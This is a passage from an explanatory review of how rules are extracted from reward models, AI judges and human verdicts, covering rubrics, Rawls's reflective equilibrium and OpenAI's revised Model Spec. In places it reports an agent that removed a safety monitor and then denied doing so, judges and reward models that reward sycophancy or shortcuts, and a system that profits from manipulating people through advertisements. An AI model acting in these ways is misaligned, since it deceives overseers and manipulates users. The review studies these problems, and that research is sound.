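Sodhi and colleagues found that early rubrics for one reward model contained many overrides, such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. Later rubrics gave each criterion a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After about 600 training steps, most of the overrides and weights had disappeared, and the judge determined how to combine the criteria. The simpler rubrics matched the reward model better on new pairs, but they show less about how the reward model resolves conflicts between criteria.

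### General users and policy experts

Sodhi and colleagues extracted rubrics from two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The table compares one of the best-scoring rubrics from each.

| | General users | Policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addresses the request directly | Delivers exactly what was requested, with few extras |
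| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight | Second of six |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when relevant | Penalised if they overshadow the request |
| Missing information | Favours a guess if the user hints at speculation | Favours one targeted question over a guess |
| Tone | Warm or confident, affirming the user's view | Natural, without excessive validation |
| Safety | No separate criterion | Short refusals of unsafe requests |

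The general users' rubric favors concrete products such as code, lists and names, which are "highly valued" even if they contain minor inaccuracies. Sodhi and colleagues worry that a chatbot trained on this preference would confidently produce whatever users asked for and make more errors that users would notice only later.

That line doesn't show that the users knowingly accepted errors. A person who can't read code may choose the answer that contains a program because it looks like what they asked for. Such users could want a working program and still often choose a broken one. The experts may have wanted the same thing and been better at spotting mistakes.

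The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect this as well as differences in preference. For example, if the experts' data contained more answers in which a chatbot pretended to have sent an email, their rubric would be more likely to mention such claims. If both reward models scored the same pairs of answers, both rubrics could be based on those pairs, but each model would still have learned from different data.

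Another reward model learned from people's judgments of how web pages looked. Its extracted rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate signal for functionality. It is less clear what the example shows about people's criteria, because the raters had compared aesthetics and the researchers do not say whether the raters could click on the buttons. If the raters saw only pictures, their choices could not show how much they cared about working buttons.

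### What 76% against 64% means

One of ARGO's results suggests that a reward model is a better source of rules than the human choices it learned from. For the general users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model smooths out noise in the choices, much as equations had smoothed out clinicians' lapses.

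However, they don't say which labels they used to score this comparison, and the answer changes what it shows.

| Labels used for scoring | What the 12-point lead would show |
|---|---|
| The reward model's, for both sets of rubrics | Rubrics trained to match the reward model match it better |
| The users' choices, for both | The reward model's labels taught the rubrics more about users than the users' own choices did |
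| For each set, the kind it was trained on | The reward model is easier to predict than the users |

Elsewhere, they use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the reward model on new pairs, so the first possibility is the most likely. The 76% would then measure what is called fidelity for other extracted rules.

Fidelity of 76% is compatible with no improvement in agreement with people. Suppose that the reward model matches 75% of users' choices, and that the rubric's departures from the reward model are unrelated to the reward model's own errors. The rubric would then match

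0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 63%

of users' choices. The 75% is invented, but it shows that the whole lead could disappear if both sets of rubrics were scored against people.

Besides containing less noise, a reward model could be an easier target because it gives the same answer every time. It may also rely on a shortcut, such as length, that is easy to put into a rubric. And since the reward model and the judge are both language models, they are likely to share habits that people lack.

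To test whether the reward model removes noise or is just easier to imitate, researchers could have several general users judge each pair in a new set, then score both sets of rubrics against the majority judgment. If the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels still did better, the reward model would have helped by removing noise. If they did better only against the reward model's labels, it would just have been easier to imitate. A reward model is not always necessary. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) learned rubrics directly from as few as 70 preference samples and reports that they rivalled or outperformed fully trained reward models.

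### Where a line about confidence comes from

According to one line in the general users' rubric, the reward model seems to prefer an "affirmative, confident tone confirming the user's hint". Perhaps the users like such answers, and the reward model has learned this correctly. Perhaps they chose answers for being complete, and the reward model learned to favor a confident tone because complete answers tended to have one. Or the reward model may hardly respond to tone, and the line may help only because of how the judge reads it, for example as a reason to mark down answers that avoid the question.

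The line may also have no effect. ARGO scores a rubric as a whole, so a useless line can remain in a good rubric. The language model that writes the rubrics was presumably trained on much text about flattering chatbots, and could add such a line without any evidence from this reward model.

To find out, researchers could write pairs of answers with the same content, one confident and one hedged, and show them to the original kind of user and to the reward model. They could also run the judge on ordinary pairs with and without the line.

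| Result | Most likely origin of the line |
|---|---|
| Users and the reward model both favour the confident answer | The users' taste |
| Only the reward model favours it | A shortcut |
| Neither favours it, but deleting the line makes the judge match the reward model less well | The judge's reading |
| Neither favours it, and deleting the line changes nothing | The writer's own assumptions |

Some of the answers should be wrong. If users stop favouring confidence when they learn that an answer is wrong, they were probably treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

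Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran most of this experiment for five other features. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and language models acting as judges.

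Their results include an apparent example of each of the first three origins. Reward models and people both favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing vague answers and jargon, which suggests that the reward models were relying on shortcuts. Language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while reward models chose it about as often as people did. If a rubric extracted with such a judge mentions flattery, the judge is a plausible source.

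Despite similar overall rates, the reward models' choices between flattering and plain answers differed from the majority's on about 41% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Misjudging where a reward model's preference came from can make the model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to disfavour each feature. Disagreement with people about vague answers fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had favoured lists about as much as people did.

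Nobody has run the full test for confidence. Fein and colleagues found in their hedging results that reward models respond to it, which makes the judge's reading a less likely explanation, but they didn't ask people to judge the same pairs. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "assertive decisiveness" among six possible shortcuts in one reward model. Its example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". A language model helped to select the six because they seemed unrelated to quality, so the list doesn't show that users are indifferent to them. The list also includes adding precise statements of uncertainty, so the same reward model may reward both confident and carefully uncertain wording.

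He and colleagues also show why matching a reward model's choices isn't enough. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested each explanation by editing the answers. Adding the named feature to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing it from the winning answer should lower that answer's score. In the best versions, the explanations correctly predicted the reward model's choice 82% to 92% of the time but passed both editing tests only 38% to 48% of the time. The editor was also a language model, and its errors may explain some of the failures. Even so, rubrics checked only for fidelity, as ARGO's were, could contain many lines that would fail the editing tests.

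The judge can also go against a written instruction. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between answers while following Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, then fitted weights to a set of rubric criteria. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

### Rules from a judge and rules as rewards

Developers also use language models directly as safety judges, without a reward model. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, which extracts general rules from such a judge. In one example, a judge wrongly classifies as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A second language model suggests concepts for and against that verdict, such as "cutting off heads" and "culinary context". GloVE keeps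 only the concepts that fit the words that most influenced the judge. It then merges similar concepts from many cases into rules such as "harmful if violent terminology, despite sports context".

Unlike the policy models fitted to safety annotators, these rules include considerations on both sides. But the "despite" part is a second condition rather than an exception. GloVE applies the rule only when a text contains both the violent wording and something on the "despite" list, so a violent threat that doesn't mention sport would have to match some other rule.

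The rules' fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of the highest figures came from collections of harmful prompts, where always answering "harmful" would do about as well. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fidelity was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other. Gajcin and colleagues asked 18 coworkers to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those who read GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read a simpler method's rules. Even someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly could not have expected to do much better than 60% to 74%, though the researchers attribute the participants' low accuracy to the difficulty of the rules.

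Another approach is to make the reward model readable from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one whose score is a weighted sum of features found by a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. The model computes its score with these same weights, so there is no loss of fidelity. However, the feature names are still inferred by a language model from examples and may be wrong, and a readable feature can still be a shortcut.

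*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) turns extracted rules back into rewards. Wang and Xiong had a reasoning model explain 256 choices from the UltraFeedback dataset, then drew rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. While training a chatbot, they used a smaller language model to check each answer against every rule, and added the share of rules it satisfied to the reward model's score. On a standard test that corrects for answer length, the chatbot beat GPT-4 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best chatbot trained without the rules.

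This doesn't show that the rules captured what people want, because language models made the choices in UltraFeedback. The gain also depended on two things the researchers added by hand. They rescaled the reward from the rules, and they told the checker to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. Two versions without these additions scored 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than training without any rules.

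## Using extracted rules to specify what an AI system should value

Wang and Xiong used their extracted rules directly as rewards in further training. Developers can also audit a dataset with extracted rules before training on it, or use the rules as the first draft of a specification that people then revise. A rule has to meet different requirements for each of these three uses.

| Use | What must be true of the rule | What need not be true |
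|---|---|---|
| Auditing data | A model trained on the data would learn it | That people respond to the feature, or approve of it |
| Drafting a specification | People can understand it, try it on cases and change it | That anyone ever followed it, or that it is complete |
| Training target | It gives verdicts people endorse, as the executor reads it, on the cases that training produces | That the judges could have stated it |

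In an audit, finding a shortcut is as useful as finding a real criterion, because the model may learn either. The natural test is to change the data and retrain, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed 1,000 votes about refusals. An artifact of the extraction method, however, would mislead the auditor, and nobody has edited answers to check whether individual lines of ARGO's rubrics are such artifacts.

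An extracted rule has to meet the strictest conditions when it is used as a training target, because the system will act on its mistakes. If the rule is only a draft, it can contain mistakes as long as people have a good way of finding them.

### Principles that were in nobody's head

The strongest case for drafting comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, this was his first published article, and it grew out of a doctoral dissertation in which he had turned away from analysing the meaning of moral words.

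Rawls begins by choosing the judges. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the relevant facts, be willing to change their minds, try to take their own prejudices into account, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He doesn't require them to accept any particular principle, because that would make it circular to use their verdicts as evidence for principles.

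He then selects which verdicts to use and calls them considered judgments. The judge must not gain from the verdict or suffer for it. The conflict must be real, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned. She must feel certain of her verdict and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases in the same way.

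Much of the data that researchers now extract rules from would not meet these conditions. The driverless-car and kidney dilemmas are hypothetical. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own requests, so they have something to gain. The same person gave different answers to the controversial kidney questions on different days.

The next step is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts, case by case. Rawls insists that an explication is "not a theory about the actual causes" of the judgments. He could therefore accept principles that are only paramorphic, meaning that they reproduce the verdicts without describing how people reached them. He does require the principles to be in ordinary language and few in number, since a separate principle for each case would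 achieve nothing.

Rawls gives four reasons for accepting a principle, and matching the verdicts of competent judges is only one of them. The principle should also win over those judges after open discussion and settle hard cases in a way they find acceptable. Finally, when the principle conflicts with one of their verdicts, they should sometimes decide that the verdict was wrong. For example, people often blame someone for a trait he would have had whatever he chose, but they may withdraw the blame when reminded of the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits. Rawls considers it desirable, but not essential, to find out what went wrong with the original verdict, such as a factual mistake or a bias.

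Rawls later called the result of this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). MedEthEx's designers had hoped to work the same way.

On this view, a rule can be useful even if nobody had it in mind. Suppose researchers extract the rule "a reply is unsafe if it leaves a dangerous false belief uncorrected" from some raters' labels. The raters may have been reacting to something else, such as a flippant tone. If the raters try the rule on new cases, including some where it overturns their own labels, and still think it is right, it belongs in the specification. The moderator, by contrast, would presumably reject the rule about new accounts as soon as she saw it.

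However, people can accept a principle too easily. Maier's subjects were confident that a hint had helped them when it had not, and people may abandon a correct verdict because a principle is well phrased. Rawls's requirement of open discussion offers some protection. Giving people two drafts that fit their verdicts about equally well, along with the cases on which the drafts differ, would also help.

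Rawls also preferred to look for principles in cases that are not especially difficult, then test them on difficult ones. This suits the kidney choices, where people gave consistent answers only to the easy questions. But several principles may fit the easy cases, so the difficult ones are still needed to choose between them.

### What people want and where they go wrong

A person in reflective equilibrium can say that one of her verdicts was a mistake, but a system that only observes her behaviour isn't told this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how they err.

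They describe a person by two things. The reward function *R* gives the value she places on each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and contains all her reasoning, biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy *π*, which is what she does in every possible situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy *π* perfectly, so watching her for longer would add no information. Even so, every reward function *R* is compatible with her behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs *π*.

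Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of 990 possible hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she stays in and compares hands. The table gives five explanations for her call. The first two are theirs, and the other three apply their general constructions to the same hand.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
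|---|---|
| To win money | She goes by the cards, expects to win and takes the best action |
| To let Bob win, because she is attracted to him | She goes by his confidence, expects to lose and takes the best action |
| To let Bob win | She goes by the cards, expects to win and takes the worst action for her purpose |
| To call | She does whatever she wants most |
| Nothing | She calls regardless of what she wants |

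We could rule out the second explanation by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. The last three are harder to remove, because each has a version that fits everything she would ever do. The third, for example, reverses both her aim and her way of pursuing it, and the two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

Choosing the simplest explanation of Alice's behavior would probably not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Once a program describes what Alice does, a few more instructions can add that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. Reversing both her aim and her planner also takes only a few instructions. A realistic account would have to state how strong each of her biases is, so it would probably be longer than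 these absurd ones.

This last step has an argument behind it but no proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but that account would then already be built into the language.

### Assumptions that get around the problem

All the replies add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, that can't be learned from observation. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. The kidney models used this assumption to convert a patient's lead in points into a probability of being chosen. The assumption rules out an Alice who always does the worst thing for herself, but it also makes any consistent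 mistake look like a preference. The clinicians in Meehl's data regularly gave signs of illness too much weight, and a model that assumed random mistakes would treat this as something they valued.

Other researchers assume particular biases, such as impatience, and estimate their strength along with the person's preferences. Researchers could also examine the decision-maker's internal process. If Alice were a program, her code might include a step that estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We could use such steps to infer what she wants only if they were labelled accurately, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

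People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some normative assumptions, which researchers could try to write down. They are more doubtful about letting each person decide which of her own choices were irrational, since her answer can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

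Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment are normative assumptions too. Verdicts given under threat, for personal gain or in ignorance of the facts are more likely to be wrong, but no one could learn this from a list of verdicts alone. Similarly, judges' response to defendants' faces counts as an error only because the law requires judges to consider risk.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't rule out extracting rules, but anyone using those rules to choose a training target needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Anyone who treats the best-fitting rule as the target has assumed that all of the judges' regular habits are desirable. An auditor doesn't need such a standard, because a model trained on the judges' verdicts will learn their mistakes too.

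### When a value and a surface feature go together

When a person's choices fit two explanations, it matters in practice which one an AI system will favour. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant could learn to recommend doctors who explain things well, or just family doctors.

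To test this, the researchers showed language models a series of choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. In every choice, a value was paired with a surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoided harm and adapted to its users over one that corrected past errors and behaved the same for everyone. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that did not adapt or an error-correcting tool that did. The score is the share of predictions that followed the value.

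The researchers took six values from W. D. Ross's list of duties, which MedEthEx also drew on, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They chose 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address, after asking people which preferences seemed shallow and which seemed to reflect deep values. They put 12,000 questions to each of nine models, which were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.

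| Instructions to the model | All models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| Reason step by step first | 25% | 19% | 37% |
| Generalise from the user's underlying value | 33% | 25% | 44% |

All nine models favoured the surface feature, following the value less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The results varied more between values, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, both well above the average.

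Predicting from the surface feature isn't always a mistake. The earlier choices fitted both explanations perfectly, and some people care more about whether a tool adapts to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. They point out that models scored far below 50% even when told to follow the value, an instruction that removed the doubt about what the researchers wanted. However, the models still had to work out which value it was. When the researchers named the values, language models matched them to the options accurately.

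People predicted the expected choice 91% of the time on similar tasks, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Nobody seems to have asked people to infer the value from the same examples, so we don't know whether they would have beaten the models. The nine models are several generations old, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones, though the design is still useful for testing them.

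The number of examples made almost no difference. Models followed the value about 30% of the time whether they had seen a handful of choices, 20 or 40, as one would expect when each new choice repeats the same coincidence. Asking the user one question could resolve the ambiguity that remained after 40 choices. This is a good reason to turn verdicts into a written draft, because a user who reads "prefers tools that adapt to their users" can say that she doesn't care about that. But if a language model proposes the principles, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, it may tend to propose the surface feature and leave out the value.

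### Risks of turning verdicts into policy

If the judges are prejudiced, a rule that accurately captures their verdicts will be prejudiced too, and writing it into a specification gives the prejudice official standing. The best reply is that prejudice is easier to find and remove in a written rule than in a network trained directly on the same verdicts, which would act on the prejudice but contain no line to delete. Rawls's procedure also allows judges to withdraw a verdict that they can trace to bias.

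This reply works only if people can recognise the prejudice in the wording. A rule like "Prefer defendants who look well-groomed" may seem harmless until somebody checks how it affects poor defendants. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out when principles have to fit many people's judgments, but a prejudice that nearly everyone in the group shares won't. Reviewers should therefore see how a draft affects different groups, and should include some of the people it affects.

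A single set of rules also tends to describe the majority and overlook people such as the Community Alignment annotators who preferred prose to lists. Making each rule a default that people can change works well for formatting, but not for allocating kidneys, where people can't each set their own rule.

Rawls's approach to disagreement is more cautious than a majority vote. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third don't know, he says there is no considered judgment. A method that followed him would report that it had found no rule. Someone may still have to decide, and when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, one of Rawls's principles of justice is to choose between them by an impartial lottery, such as drawing the highest card. On the kidney question that split people almost evenly, a lottery would give both patients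 a chance. The split doesn't prove that their claims are equal, but it is poor evidence that one is stronger.

Optimisation is a risk mainly for rules that serve as training targets. Suppose that a rule overrates only 1 in 100 of a chatbot's answers, but gives those answers its highest scores. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one that scores best, the chance that it is an overrated one is

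1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

assuming that the errors are independent. A check on ordinary answers would have found the rule 99% accurate. Developers can respond by repeatedly collecting human verdicts on the answers that the chatbot now produces, revising the rule and limiting how far the chatbot drifts between checks. This is probably the best available remedy, provided that people can still judge the new answers.

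A system that acts in the world may also change the people whose preferences it is meant to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They show that this can pay even when the system thinks it unlikely that people want what they have been manipulated into wanting. In an invented example, the system is 99% sure that a person wants what she seems to want. Ordinary help is worth 10 units. Manipulating her into pursuing something very easy to supply is worth 5 if the system is right about her and 2,000 if it is wrong:

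0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 24.95

The system would expect to do better by manipulating her. Asking for her judgment again afterward wouldn't help, because she would now approve. A developer can decide not to treat choices made after manipulation as evidence of what someone wants, but would then need a way to tell manipulation from persuasion.

The remaining risk is losing whatever the rules leave out, such as the unease that some people felt about their kidney choices. Particularists would expect every list of rules to have such gaps. The best reply is that rules can decide the cases they were checked on and leave the rest to a person. Rawls expected satisfactory principles for only limited areas of moral judgment, with ethics advancing "piece by piece". But a person or a model then has to recognise when a case falls outside the rules.

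### Five values and fewer rules

OpenAI did not extract its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, from anyone's verdicts, but it faced the same choice between stating rules and relying on the model's judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision, on the grounds that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

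The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants the model to adapt its style to what people prefer.

OpenAI kept many rules, along with a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. One of the stronger defaults is to approach questions objectively. A user can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one just because the user seems likely to prefer it.

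This is a sensible division. A general rule about style would gain little and would override the minority, since tastes vary and a user who dislikes bullet points can say so. Safety mistakes can harm people who aren't in the conversation and can't object. The default of objectivity covers a case where learning from people's choices is especially likely to go wrong, because people may choose answers that flatter them.

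Deciding what counts as style is a value judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI also cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious, and he disputes that loving humanity is a matter of style. He also points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Without harder examples, how the model settles conflicts depends largely on what it learned elsewhere, as it did when language models applied extracted constitutions.

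To help specify what an AI system should value, OpenAI could collect people's considered judgments on cases where, say, honesty and care conflict, extract a few candidate principles, and ask the same people and others to criticise them. If the result is still too complicated to state briefly, the document that specifies the system's values could include the worked examples instead of a rule.

The revised Spec also addresses the problem of separating wants from mistakes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should let her decide whether the email is a mistake rather than treat its prediction of regret as her decision. The model must still judge when a warning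 is worth giving, and she might decide differently tomorrow, but she can at least correct a wrong guess about what she wants.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that a week before the revision, the company said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Relying on judgment makes such failures harder to define and often harder to detect, because two thoughtful readers may disagree about whether a model acted with care, while anyone can check whether it followed a rule about bullet points.

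Researchers could look for such failures by applying extraction to the model's own judgments. They could collect its verdicts on cases where two of the five values conflict, extract the rule it appears to follow, and run a counterfactual test on that rule. A model can answer many thousands of variations, whereas a clinician would tire after a few hundred profiles. If the extracted rule passed the test and differed from what OpenAI intended, OpenAI would know which behaviour to correct.
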